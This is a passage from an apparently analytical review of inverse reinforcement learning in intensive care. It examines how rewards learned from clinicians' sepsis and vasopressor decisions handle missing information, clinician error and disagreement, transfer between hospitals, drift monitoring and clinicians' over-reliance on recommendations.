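| What the algorithm saw | Action matching, ordinary IRL | Action matching with zₙ | Average size of zₙ |
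|---|---|---|---|
| All measurements and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |
| Weak predictors and time | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |

Adding the weak predictors hardly changed the size, while adding all the measurements cut it by more than half. The measure therefore depends on how relevant the added information is to the decisions, not just on the number of columns in the dataset.

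The algorithm is scored on the same decisions it was fitted to, so the rise from 63 to 89 per cent is not a gain in predicting what doctors will do. With 30 reference points and four treatments, each stay has 120 adjustable numbers for about 60 decisions. The algorithm reaches about 90 per cent even when its only input is the time. A new patient has no decisions from which to learn zₙ, which leaves only the shared reward. Benac and colleagues compare their result with the 50 to 60 per cent that earlier methods achieved on the same task, but the fair figure for that comparison is 63 per cent.

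The size has no natural unit, so 5.6 is not a count of missing measurements. Benac and colleagues keep the randomness of the choice rule fixed because changing it would change the scale of zₙ. They also expect the method to struggle when a patient's state includes many more measurements, since the reference points would need much more data.

The method depends on the assumption that doctors are nearly optimal. If a doctor made a poor decision, or two doctors had different habits, the method would use zₙ to explain the difference as missing information. The 5.6 that remains with all measurements is therefore the least unrecorded information needed to make the doctors look nearly optimal, and it is not evidence that they were.

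The method also does not recover what the doctors saw. A bonus for giving fluid at a certain blood pressure could reflect cold skin, a bedside ultrasound or a colleague's advice. A team could add a candidate measurement to the data, such as a nurse's assessment, and see whether zₙ shrinks. It could also show clinicians the moments with the largest corrections and ask what a doctor might have noticed there. If the clinicians can't think of anything, the decision itself is worth reviewing.

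## Learning from clinicians who err or disagree

Some decisions in the charts are mistakes that no missing measurement would justify. An IRL algorithm cannot identify them, because it assumes that clinicians chose the best treatment, or nearly so, and finds a reward that makes their choices sensible. If a unit treats patients in a certain way out of habit, bias or lack of equipment, the algorithm will still find a reward that fits, and a clinician who reads that reward will see the practice presented as a goal.

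Suppose the doctors in the vasopressor example put the drug's penalty at 0.1. The drug raises the chance of normal pressure from 0.3 to 0.8, so with σ at 1 they treat in 60 per cent of hours. If the unit has a free infusion pump only half the time, patients get the drug in 30 per cent of hours. The loop has no data on pumps, so it fits this lower rate with a penalty of 1.35, which makes the doctors appear to dislike the drug more than they value normal blood pressure.

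### Errors, values and changing goals

Doctors depart from a single shared goal in several ways, and a single reward can represent only some of them:

| What happens | What a single reward makes of it |
|---|---|
| Random error: a tired doctor picks the wrong dose | The choice rule absorbs it as randomness (σ) |
| Systematic error: doctors underrate a drug | The error ends up in the weights |
| Differing values: some doctors dislike a drug more than others | The reward describes an average doctor |
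| Changing goals: first restore the pressure, later stop the drug | The reward fits only if the state shows when the goal changes |

The graded choice rule accounts for random error only if doctors make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Systematic error is a bigger problem. If doctors wrongly believe that the vasopressor raises the chance of normal pressure only to 0.5, they will treat less often, and an analyst who uses the correct figure of 0.8 will infer a penalty of 0.4 instead of 0.1.

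Averaging over doctors who disagree can produce a reward that none of them holds. Suppose half the doctors put the penalty at 0.1 and half at 0.9, and all of them choose very consistently (σ = 0.1). The first group treats in 98 per cent of hours and the second in 2 per cent. Together they treat in half of all hours, which fits a single penalty of 0.5. A doctor with that penalty would be indifferent between treating and waiting, but every doctor in the unit has a firm preference.

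An unusual decision in a chart could have any of these causes, or it could be a sensible response to something the chart omits.

### Removing the stays that depart from consensus

In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) tried to remove poor decisions from the data before learning the final reward. They used MIMIC-IV data from 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, and sorted the readings for each condition into 200 states. Doctors treating low blood pressure had four options: no treatment, a vasopressor, a single injection of epinephrine, or both drugs. Those treating sepsis had five, including antibiotics and ventilation.

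The team first learned a maximum-entropy reward from all the stays and took it as the doctors' consensus. It then gave each stay a score:

C = exp( (1/n) Σₜ [r_chosen(t) − r_best(t)] )

Here *n* is the number of steps in the stay, r_chosen(t) is the expected reward of the patient's next state under the doctor's treatment, and r_best(t) is the expected reward under the treatment that the learned reward favours. A stay that always follows the consensus scores 1. The team removed the half of the stays that deviated most and learned a second reward from the rest, reasoning that a stay with a few visible mistakes probably contains others that the first reward does not reveal.

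The score covers only one step ahead, so a treatment whose benefit comes later can count as a mistake. It also averages over the whole stay, which hides single grave errors. A stay with a shortfall of 0.5 at one step in 100 scores 0.995, whereas a stay with a shortfall of 0.02 at every step scores 0.98, so the team would remove the second stay first.

For low blood pressure, pruning hardly changed the 25 best-scoring states, whose average mean pressure went from 68.6 to 68.8 mmHg. The 25 worst-scoring states changed more, with their average level of AST, an enzyme that damaged liver cells release, rising from 858 to 2,067 units per litre. The second reward therefore places patients with severe liver damage more clearly at the bottom.

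More worryingly, patients in the sepsis reward's 25 highest-ranked states were breathing an average of 97 per cent oxygen before pruning and 100 per cent after it. Bovenzi and colleagues describe the pruned values as closer to clinical norms, but a patient who needs pure oxygen is very ill. A clinician should reject a reward that ranks such states highest, whether the cause is a data problem or the learning method.

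Pruning had no significant link with death in hospital (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). Bovenzi and colleagues rightly point out that death is only one outcome and that patients differ in how ill they are at the start, but this leaves only the doctors' own average behaviour to support calling the removed stays suboptimal. Stays with low scores did tend to end in states with low rewards, but this is weak confirmation because both figures come from learned rewards. For low blood pressure, the relationship also levelled off above the lowest fifth of scores, which suggests that many of the removed stays ended no worse than those the team kept.

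The team removed similar shares of stays from most demographic groups, but a larger share from Hispanic patients with sepsis. Among patients with low blood pressure, treatment fell further short of the consensus for Black patients than for White patients, for single patients than for married ones, and for patients on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes) than for those on Medicare (mainly for people over 65). The paper reports these differences for sepsis in its introduction, but they appeared only for low blood pressure in its statistical tests. The differences are small, with a gap between Black and White patients of 0.0098 on a reward scale from −1 to 1.

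### Why consensus is not correctness

Bovenzi and colleagues conclude that Black patients would benefit more than White patients from consensus treatment. This follows only if the consensus is right for Black patients, but 86 per cent of the patients with low blood pressure whose treatment shaped the consensus were White.

Agreement among doctors is good evidence when they err independently and are right more often than not. But doctors in one hospital train together and follow the same protocols, so they also share mistakes. Suppose 100 doctors treat identical patients, and 70 give a litre of fluid that does harm while 30 withhold it. The first reward scores giving the fluid above withholding it. If we keep only the half of the stays that best fit that reward, all 50 remaining doctors gave the fluid, so the second reward can score giving it above withholding it by any margin, as in the earlier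 example of a doctor who always treats. Pruning hides the disagreement and discards the only records that show how patients fare without the fluid.

Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that a poor first reward could lead the program to discard good data. They suggest either running the first stage from several random starts and removing only the stays that score badly every time, or removing fewer stays in each round. Both changes would help with an unstable reward, but neither would help with a habit that most doctors share. Pruning works best on occasional mistakes that most colleagues would have avoided.

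### Inverse decision modelling

Another option is to keep the odd decisions and explain them. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) distinguish three kinds of analysis, following decision theory. Normative analysis works out the ideal decisions, descriptive analysis records what people actually decide, and prescriptive analysis looks for ways to bring those decisions closer to the ideal. In their main example, they fix the reward in advance as the ideal and learn how doctors depart from it.

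The model divides a decision into two parts. The doctor first turns test results into a belief about the patient and then chooses an action on the basis of that belief. Three learned quantities describe how this can go wrong:

- Flexibility is how readily the doctor departs from a default, such as a guideline, when another action promises more reward.
- Optimism is how far the doctor's picture of the world leans towards what would be convenient, for instance by treating a test as more informative than it is.
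- Adaptivity is how well the doctor copes with surprising changes of belief. A doctor who copes badly may settle on a diagnosis too early.

The choice rule extends the graded rule of Ziebart and colleagues:

π(a | z) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(Q(z, a)/α)

Here *z* is the doctor's belief, π₀ is the default, and Q(z, a) is the long-run value the doctor expects from action *a*, based on beliefs that may be mistaken. A small α means high flexibility.

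A simulated diagnosis shows what this adds to IRL. A patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy, and each test is right 70 per cent of the time. The doctor loses 1 point for each test, gains 10 for a correct diagnosis and loses 36 for a wrong one. The chance of illness is 84 per cent after two positive tests and 93 per cent after three. A doctor with accurate beliefs waits for the third positive test before diagnosing illness.

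Two other simulated doctors declare the patient ill after the second test. One is too optimistic and overreacts to positive results, while the other reads the results correctly but settles for less evidence. Ordinary Bayesian IRL estimated the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at 2.7 times the reward for a correct one for the first doctor and 2.6 times for the second, with margins of about 0.3. The true ratio was 3.6 for both. A clinician who read these rewards would think both doctors care too little about misdiagnosis, when they care as much as they should. With the true reward fixed, Jarrett and colleagues could distinguish the two. The difference matters because the first doctor needs to know the test's error rate and the second needs to order another test.

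The simulated doctors followed the method's assumed model, but real doctors may not. Jarrett and colleagues also studied when clinicians ordered brain scans for 1,737 participants in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They set a penalty of 1 point for each scan and a reward of 2.5 points for becoming more than 90 per cent certain of the patient's condition. The clinicians' estimated optimism, where 0 means neutral beliefs, was 0.26 for all patients but below 0.002 for women, patients over 75 and carriers of a genetic risk factor. Jarrett and colleagues note that more caution with these groups agrees with medical knowledge. However, the estimates depend on the point values they chose, and research studies often schedule scans by protocol, so a missing scan may not reflect anyone's judgement.

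A method must fix the reward in advance to learn about clinicians' mistakes from their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the same decisions can come from good goals pursued badly or odd goals pursued well. Jarrett and colleagues therefore present their results as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour, not as a finding about what clinicians actually think.

### Smart Imitator

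In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that experts can define bad decisions more reliably than good ones. With clinicians, they wrote rules that flag a treatment step according to what happened next. The diabetes rule flags a step if fasting glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over recent months, have both risen by the next visit. One sepsis rule gives a point if the SOFA score rises, a second point if lactate rises and ends above 2, and a third if mean pressure falls and ends below 65. It flags the step if the total is above the average for similar patients.

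The method then builds three policies. The first imitates the flagged steps. The second learns to resemble the remaining steps and avoid the flagged ones. The third chooses between the first two at random, with equal probability. A neural network learns a reward that ranks the second policy highest and the first lowest, and the method then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to search for the policy that maximizes this reward.

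Using records of 12,305 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, Perera and colleagues estimate that mortality would be 11.9 per cent under the final policy, compared with 14.8 per cent under the best competing method and 21.4 per cent under the doctors. For 1,601 patients with diabetes at a Singapore hospital, they estimate that 58 per cent would end with high HbA1c under the policy, compared with 66 per cent under the best competing method and 74 per cent under the doctors.

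Neither treatment policy has been tried on patients. The sepsis estimate has an effective sample size of 860 treatment steps, about 2 per cent of the 37,915 in the test data. The team also derived the mortality figure indirectly, from the death rates of patients grouped by expected reward.

More fundamentally, the flagging rules rate a decision by its result, even though a patient can get worse on the best available treatment. Comparing similar patients helps, but whenever their results vary, some patients will do worse than average even if every doctor chose perfectly. The rules also measure good care by whether a patient's readings improve within four hours, and the AI Clinician's developers warned that treatments can improve such readings while worsening long-term survival. The learned reward is therefore partly hand-written, and clinicians can't easily see this because the reward is a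 neural network.

### Rewards without an optimal demonstrator

Nobody has to label individual decisions in the method of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Instead, someone declares a limit ε for each demonstrator, the most by which that person's results could fall short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward that respects all the limits:

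J*(R) − J_k(R) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k

J*(R) is the highest expected total that any policy can earn under reward R, and J_k(R) is what demonstrator *k* earns.

In the vasopressor example, suppose doctor A treats in 60 per cent of hours and doctor B in 90 per cent, and each has a limit of 0.1 on average loss per hour. If the drug's penalty *c* is below 0.5, the best policy is always to treat, so doctor A loses 0.5 − *c* in each of the 40 per cent of hours without treatment. Doctor A's average loss is within the limit only if *c* is at least 0.25. If *c* is above 0.5, the best policy is never to treat, so doctor B loses *c* − 0.5 in each treated hour, and the average is within the limit only if *c* is at most 0.61. Together, the two doctors' decisions place *c* between 0.25 and 0.61, without any assumption about why they erred.

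A limit that is too strict can exclude the true penalty. If the true penalty were 0.1, doctor A would fall short by 0.16, which is more than the declared limit of 0.1 allows.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of possible rewards. The set can also approach the rewards of an ideal demonstrator even when no real demonstrator is close to ideal, provided their behaviour rules out enough of the wrong rewards. They tested their method on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. Under the reward learned from a single demonstrator, the truly best policy fell 0.389 short of the optimum. With all 20, the gap was 0.043, while for a maximum-entropy method it stayed near 0.55. The method also beat maximum entropy in training a language model to use arithmetic tools.

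The study uses no medical data. A hospital counterpart might be a group of specialists who each handle one part of a patient's care well. An auditor would also welcome a set of rewards instead of a single one. But nobody in a hospital knows how far each doctor falls short of the best possible care. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits on this shortfall and tightening them while monitoring performance. In medicine, that monitoring would again depend on off-policy evaluation.

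### Different goals, and goals that change during a stay

Islam's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, drops the assumption of a single goal. One method sorts patients' stays into groups and learns a separate reward for each group. Another, called THEMES, also divides each stay into phases and learns a reward for each phase. The clinical tests used septic shock records from Christiana Care, the Mayo Clinic and MIMIC-III, with 14 measurements per patient.

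On MIMIC-III, the F1 score, a measure of predictive accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.62 with one reward, 0.76 with a reward for each group and 0.85 with phases as well. The gains were smaller at Christiana Care (0.62, 0.60 and 0.70) and the Mayo Clinic (0.60, 0.61 and 0.64). These results fit the idea that goals change during a stay, but they don't prove it. A doctor who always wants normal pressure at the lowest possible dose will also treat a patient differently on the third day than on the first, because the patient has changed.

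Islam also uses patients' outcomes to judge decisions. A method called HALIDE gives more weight to stays that a predictor of shock ranks as better. Learning from all stays in this way raised the F1 score on MIMIC-III to 0.87. At Christiana Care, HALIDE scored only 0.63, below the 0.72 of a weighted version of THEMES that learned only from good stays.

The latest method, CCHAL, weights individual decisions. For each moment in a stay, it finds the 15 most similar moments in stays that ended well and the 15 most similar in stays that ended in shock, among patients with the same initial risk. The moment gets little weight if doctors in both groups chose the same treatments, and more if they chose differently. CCHAL then multiplies this weight by an estimate of how much the decision contributed to the outcome, and looks for a reward that scores the good stays above the bad ones.

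At the Mayo Clinic, CCHAL had an F1 score of 0.861, compared with 0.838 for THEMES. At Christiana Care, CCHAL scored 0.675 and THEMES 0.668. The two methods performed equally on MIMIC-III. Removing the estimate of each decision's contribution lowered CCHAL's Mayo score to 0.702.

All this assumes that outcomes reflect the quality of care after adjusting for initial risk. CCHAL divides initial risk into only two levels. Within the higher level, the sickest patients are more likely both to go into shock and to receive aggressive treatment, so the method could learn to treat aggressive care as a sign of failure. Islam warns that quality rankings may reflect clinicians' experience and the mix of patients they see. The reward is also hard to audit, because it scores combinations of patient groups and behaviour patterns that a clinician would first have to interpret.

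### Describing or prescribing

Every method for correcting imperfect decisions needs a standard. The pruning study uses majority practice, inverse decision modelling uses a reward that the researchers specified, and Smart Imitator uses a set of expert rules. Kim and colleagues use declared limits, and Islam uses outcomes. A reward corrected in this way describes what clinicians would do if they met the standard, rather than what they do.

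An auditor needs to know whether a reward is descriptive or prescriptive, because the tests differ. A descriptive reward should account for the decisions in the records, including those that reflect bad habits, so removing half the stays from the data makes it less complete. A prescriptive reward may predict doctors' decisions poorly and still be right, but it needs supporting evidence from patients' outcomes.

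The unit with too few infusion pumps could use both. The penalty of 1.35 summarises how often its patients get the drug, and together with the doctors' own estimate of 0.1, it would give a manager a reason to buy pumps. But a system that used the 1.35 penalty to recommend treatment would withhold the drug from patients even after the pumps arrived.

When the two kinds of reward differ, someone has to decide whether to follow the doctors or the standard. The doctors in the records and the developers both have an interest in the answer, and the developers may settle it without discussion when they choose a flagging rule or a limit. A hospital could instead give the decision to a named group that includes clinicians from other units and someone who can speak for patients' preferences. The group should rely most on trial results where they exist. For each change to a reward weight, it would record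 the old and new weights, the evidence and who approved the change, so that later reviewers could reverse the decision.

Many disagreements in intensive care have no trial to settle them. If two groups of doctors weigh a drug's risks differently and neither has better evidence, researchers should keep a separate reward for each group, because averaging the two would produce recommendations that neither group supports.

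## Whether a learned reward holds in another hospital or year

Supporters of IRL argue that clinicians' goals are more likely than their habits to apply in a new setting. A policy copied from one hospital contains that hospital's habits, such as starting a vasopressor at a certain pressure, and these may be wrong where patients respond differently. The doctors' reasons for the habit may still hold there, so a team could combine the learned reward with local knowledge of treatment effects to work out a suitable policy. Chang and colleagues make this claim for hospitals with different treatment protocols. Economists rely on the same argument when they predict behaviour under new laws. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 study that inferred Danish consumers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used those preferences to predict how people would respond to lower taxes.

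The claim has four premises:

- Doctors in both places want the same things.
- The reward describes those goals and includes nothing specific to the original hospital.
- The original records determine the reward closely enough to settle the decisions that arise in the new hospital.
- Someone knows how patients in the new hospital respond to treatment.

### The vasopressor patient in a second hospital

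In the original hospital, the vasopressor raises the chance of normal pressure from 0.3 to 0.8, so treatment is right when the drug's penalty *c* is below 0.5. If the drug raised the chance only from 0.3 to 0.6 in a second hospital, treatment there would be right only when *c* is below 0.3.

If the original doctors always treated, their records show only that *c* is below 0.5. Penalties of 0.1 and 0.4 both fit those records perfectly, but they lead to different treatment in the second hospital:

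| Doctors' true penalty | Learned penalty | Right choice in the second hospital | Copied policy | Policy from the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Wait | Treat | Wait |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | Wait | Treat | Treat |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Treat | Treat | Wait |

When its penalty is correct, the reward prevents a mistake that the copied policy makes. If the learned penalty is 0.4 but the true one is 0.1, the reward instead causes a mistake that loses 0.2 points per hour, which copying the policy would have avoided.

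Variation in the doctors' choices helps to estimate the penalty, but not always well enough to tell which choice is better in another hospital. In the earlier example of 55 treated hours in 100, the penalty is 0.4 if σ is 0.5, 0.3 if σ is 1, and 0.1 if σ is 2. In the second hospital, a penalty of 0.4 favours waiting, 0.3 makes waiting and treating equally good, and 0.1 favours treating. More records of the same kind from the original hospital would not show which σ is right.

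### What can change between hospitals or years

Researchers use "distribution shift" for several kinds of change, and a correct reward should survive only some of them:

| What changes | Example | Should a correct reward survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The new hospital admits older, sicker people | Yes, within the range of patients the original records covered |
| Treatment effects | The same dose raises blood pressure less | Yes, but the team has to work out a new policy |
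| Available treatments | The new hospital has a drug the original one lacked | Yes if the reward scores outcomes, but a reward with a weight for each drug has none for the new one |
| Recording | The laboratory reports lactate in other units | The goal survives, but the formula needs converted inputs |
| Clinical goals | A trial changes the blood pressure doctors aim for | No |

A change in patients can also reveal that the reward omits something doctors consider. For example, doctors may aim for a higher blood pressure in patients who have had high blood pressure for years. A reward that leaves out this history averages over patients with and without it, and that average will be wrong in a hospital where more patients have it.

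A learned reward can be badly wrong at a hospital that records lab values in different units. Suppose the reward drops sharply when lactate rises above 2 mmol/L. A healthy level of 1 mmol/L equals about 9 mg/dL, so if the hospital records lactate in mg/dL and nobody converts it, the reward will score healthy patients as if they were in shock.

Doctors' goals can change without any change in medicine. Since 2015, US hospitals have reported their compliance with SEP-1, a quality measure for early sepsis care that includes giving fluids. Doctors may now give some fluids partly to satisfy the measure. The doctors in MIMIC-III did not have this motive, because its records end in 2012. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns that changes in practice over time can make sepsis tools less accurate.

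Different changes can look the same in the charts. Suppose the original doctors have a penalty of 0.4 and a σ of 0.5, and treat in 55 per cent of hours. If doctors in the second hospital treat in 45 per cent, the drug may be weaker there, as in the example above. They would also treat in 45 per cent of hours if the drug worked equally well but their penalty was 0.6, or if the hospital was short of infusion pumps. The original reward is still right if the cause is the weaker drug or the shortage, but wrong if the cause is the higher penalty.

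### When a reward can transfer

A learned reward can fail in a new hospital because it includes part of the effect that treatments had in the original hospital. In the earlier example of a patient with low or normal pressure, the shaped reward gave 4 points for using the drug at low pressure. This total combined the drug's penalty of 0.5 with a bonus of 4.5 for the normal pressure that always followed. If a patient does not respond to the drug, the pressure stays low, but a reward that scores only the state and treatment still gives 4 points for every dose. The best policy under that reward is to give the useless drug every hour, while the best policy under the original reward is never to give it.

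Adversarial IRL has a separate shaping term to absorb such bonuses. Rawat and Rust explain that this provably works if the true and learned rewards depend only on the state and each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. In a 2018 demonstration they describe, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy from an earlier adversarial method failed completely, but the reward from adversarial IRL allowed the robot to develop a new crawling gait. A hospital, however, would have to work out its new policy from records rather than by practising in a simulator.

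Patients do not respond identically to the same treatment, so the third condition fails in medicine. The first condition is also doubtful, because doctors care about the burden of a drug as well as the patient's condition. A state-only reward has no penalty for the drug, so it favours treatment in any hospital where the drug helps at all, even if the drug raises the chance of normal pressure only from 0.30 to 0.31. The additive reward of Chang and colleagues has the same limitation, because it scores only predicted measurements.

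Another way to make a reward transferable, as Cao and colleagues proved, is to learn it from places where the same goals lead to different decisions. Suppose doctors in both hospitals share the same penalty, *c*, and the same σ, but treat in 55 per cent of hours in the original hospital and 45 per cent in the second. Together, these two rates determine that *c* is 0.4 and σ is 0.5.

This works in practice only if the hospitals differ enough. If the drug raised the chance of normal pressure to 0.78 in the second hospital, almost as much as in the original, doctors there would treat in 54 per cent of hours. Counting 53 per cent instead would give an estimated penalty of 0.45, and counting 54.5 per cent would give 0.30.

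A team does not always need the exact reward. Rawat and Rust point to work showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward that fits the old behaviour. If the drug worked better in the second hospital, raising the chance of normal pressure to 0.9, treatment would be right for any penalty below 0.6. Records from doctors who always treated show that the penalty is below 0.5, so treatment would be right there whatever the exact penalty. Before using a reward elsewhere, a team can check whether all the rewards that fit the original records favour the same treatment there.

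### Transfer in simulations

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer on random decision problems with 20 states and five actions. The problems shared a reward but differed in what each action led to. Each method learned from 100 expert runs and was then tested on 1,000 new problems. The table shows each method's largest shortfall from the best possible result on any of these new problems, multiplied by 100. The problems in one set of ten training problems all differed from each other by about the same amount, while the other set included both similar and very different problems.

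| Method | Source of the demonstrations | Equally different problems | Unevenly different problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL | One problem | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning | One problem | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | Ten problems in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL | Ten problems, chosen by how much they would reveal | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward learned from one problem did worse than a copied policy, which contradicts the unqualified claim that learned rewards transfer better than copied policies. Rewards learned from varied problems did much better, although on the uneven set the method that rotated through all ten barely beat the copied policy.

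Villin and colleagues also prove that the error in a new setting has two parts. One part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the other comes from aspects of the reward that could not be learned from any of the training settings, so more demonstrations from those settings cannot reduce it. For a reward learned in one hospital, another decade of that hospital's charts may therefore help less than a year of charts from a hospital that works differently.

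When choosing among mazes, the method that selected its own training problems often picked ones where walls blocked every goal. These mazes were informative because the expert moved at random in them, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another. Medical researchers cannot change how patients respond to drugs, but they can choose which hospital's records to request next, and a hospital that lacks a common drug might be an informative choice. The result may overstate how well the method would work in medicine, because the simulated experts shared one reward and followed the assumed choice rule with a known σ.

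Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved a reward between two versions of a sepsis simulator in which patients responded differently to treatment. They learned the reward from simulated doctors in the original version, then used 25,000 patient histories from the altered version to learn how patients responded there. The transfer therefore relied on a large amount of local data.

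The usual approach learns the reward first, then treats it as fixed when working out the new policy. Hao and colleagues compared this with a method that estimates the reward and the policy together, so that errors in the reward have less effect. With 2,500 histories from the original version, the joint method cut the squared error in the estimated value of treatments by about 40 per cent. The policy hardly improved, as its shortfall fell from 0.171 to 0.168.

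A variant of the joint method reached the same shortfall of 0.168, even though its reward had more than three times the squared error of the usual approach. Good results in a new setting are therefore weak evidence that a clinician can trust the reward's individual values. The experiment also assumed that doctors in both places have the same goals, which is the hardest premise to check in hospitals.

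### Evidence from real hospitals

No published study appears to have tested a reward learned from doctors' decisions in one hospital on decisions from another hospital or from later years. Chang and colleagues split patients from a single hospital into training and test groups, so their results do not test their claim about hospitals with different protocols.

Most of the evidence on learned clinical rewards comes from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Yu and colleagues, Bica and colleagues, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, and Chan and van der Schaar all used its MIMIC-III records, and Bovenzi and colleagues and Benac and colleagues used the successor, MIMIC-IV. If these studies agree that doctors value a certain blood pressure, the agreement may reflect that hospital's protocol. Islam's dissertation also used records from Christiana Care and the Mayo Clinic, but it reports how well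 its methods predicted decisions at each site, which does not show whether a reward learned at one site fits another.

Researchers have tested treatment policies across hospitals more often than learned rewards, but those policies, such as the AI Clinician and OVISS, came from hand-written rewards. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) adds a separate analysis of 571 patients at Peking University Third Hospital to its main analysis of MIMIC-III. Such studies estimate how well a policy would perform, but they don't test whether doctors in Beijing and Boston have the same goals.

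A learned reward may be harder to move to a different department than to a different hospital. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, notes that clinical information is typically noisy, missing or delayed. In an emergency department, for example, doctors often have to act before laboratory results arrive, so a reward that scores those results would depend partly on filled-in values. Learning a new reward from emergency records would not be a simple fix, because an algorithm could wrongly infer that a doctor who is waiting for results sees little benefit in treatment.

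Models that only predict sepsis have a mixed record. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, reports that Sepsis Watch performed well in several health systems, but the Epic Sepsis Model did poorly when outside researchers tested it. Hospitals can check predictions against patient outcomes but have no comparable check on a learned reward.

Existing databases would allow a direct test of the transfer claim. A team could learn a reward from the Boston records, estimate treatment effects from the multi-hospital database used for the AI Clinician, and predict what doctors in those hospitals did. The results would support the claim if these predictions were more accurate than those of a policy copied from Boston. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the reward could be wrong or the doctors could have different goals.

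The test should also vary more than the hospital. Zhao recommends varying the calendar period, staffing, protocols, record systems, capacity and available treatments, and warns that splitting patients at random hides changes in clinical practice.

### The shift a system causes itself

Using a learned reward to choose treatments changes patients' clinical course, even in the hospital where the reward was learned. Zhao points out that a prediction model only has to be accurate for new patients, whereas a policy also has to work in the states that its own treatments produce. The further a policy departs from past practice, the less information the old records contain about those states. Action matching cannot detect failures there because, as Chang and colleagues note, it tests the policy only in states that clinicians reached.

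The paper's additive reward wrongly gives a high score to a systolic pressure of about 200. This error has little effect on the fit to the records, because clinicians rarely let pressure rise that far. But a policy that gives higher doses than clinicians do, as the paper's did, could make the error serious by bringing more patients into that range.

The order of treatments can also be new. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a benchmark built from patient data, warns that a policy based only on the patient's current state may change vasopressor doses suddenly and often. Sudden changes can cause high blood pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm. Each dose might look reasonable to a reviewer who sees one state at a time, so an audit has to include whole courses of treatment.

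A system also changes the records that a later team will learn from. Suppose doctors on their own would treat in 55 per cent of hours, and a system recommends treatment in every hour. If the doctors accept the recommendation in 80 per cent of the hours when they would have waited, they treat in 91 per cent of hours. With σ at 1, IRL on the new records would give a penalty of −1.8, as if doctors valued giving the drug nearly twice as much as normal pressure. To avoid this, the hospital could ask doctors to record their own choice before they see the recommendation, or relearn the reward from units that do not use the system.

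### What monitoring and re-audit would have to detect

Zhao recommends monitoring the treatments given, patients' outcomes overall and by subgroup, uncertainty, data quality, and how often clinicians override the system. For a learned reward, the purpose is to find out which part has stopped working, since the repairs differ:

- A jump in missing values or in the typical level of a measurement suggests a change in recording. The team should correct the inputs before it touches the reward.
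- A growing share of patients with readings outside the range that reviewers examined means that the audit no longer covers current use. Reviewers should examine the new range, and the system should make no recommendations there until they have.
- A gap between predicted and actual responses to treatment suggests a change in treatment effects or in patients. The team can keep the reward, but it has to update the model of patients' responses, work out a new policy and repeat the checks on its behaviour.
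- Repeated overrides for the same reason suggest a missing measurement or a change in goals, and the reward should go back to the reviewers.

Checking responses to treatment gives a much earlier warning than counting deaths. Suppose normal pressure used to follow 80 per cent of treated hours and now follows 60 per cent. If the hours are independent, about 50 of them give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Detecting a rise in mortality from 22.5 to 24.5 per cent with the same reliability takes about 4,700 patients. The early warning does not identify the cause. The patients are probably sicker if recovery without the drug has fallen too, but if it has not, the drug may be working less well.

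A change in goals is the hardest to detect, because a system can keep meeting the old goal while every measurement looks normal. A hospital should therefore schedule re-audits at fixed intervals and add one after a major trial, a new guideline or a new drug. Zhao wants serious drift to lead to a review, a return to the earlier arrangement, or a new prospective study. The hospital should decide in advance how much drift triggers each response and who may switch the system off.

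## Clinical trust, over-reliance and rules on independent review

However closely a hospital monitors a learned reward, its last safeguard is a clinician who refuses a bad recommendation. Trust in a system is warranted when clinicians follow its good advice and refuse its bad advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) calls this appropriate reliance. Clinicians over-rely when they follow bad advice and under-rely when they reject good advice. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. A clinician with this bias may follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the system gave no warning.

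### Why acceptance is not warranted trust

Many studies measure acceptance instead, which is the share of recommendations that clinicians follow. Suppose a system gives three doctors the same 100 recommendations, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad:

| Doctor | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 100% |
| Refuses only the bad advice | 90 | 0 | 90% |
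| Refuses one recommendation in ten at random | 81 | 9 | 90% |

The second and third doctors have the same acceptance rate, but nine of the third doctor's patients get a bad treatment. Researchers can tell these doctors apart only if their experiment includes advice they know to be bad. Some experiments include none, such as the one in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, where participants saw only correct advice.

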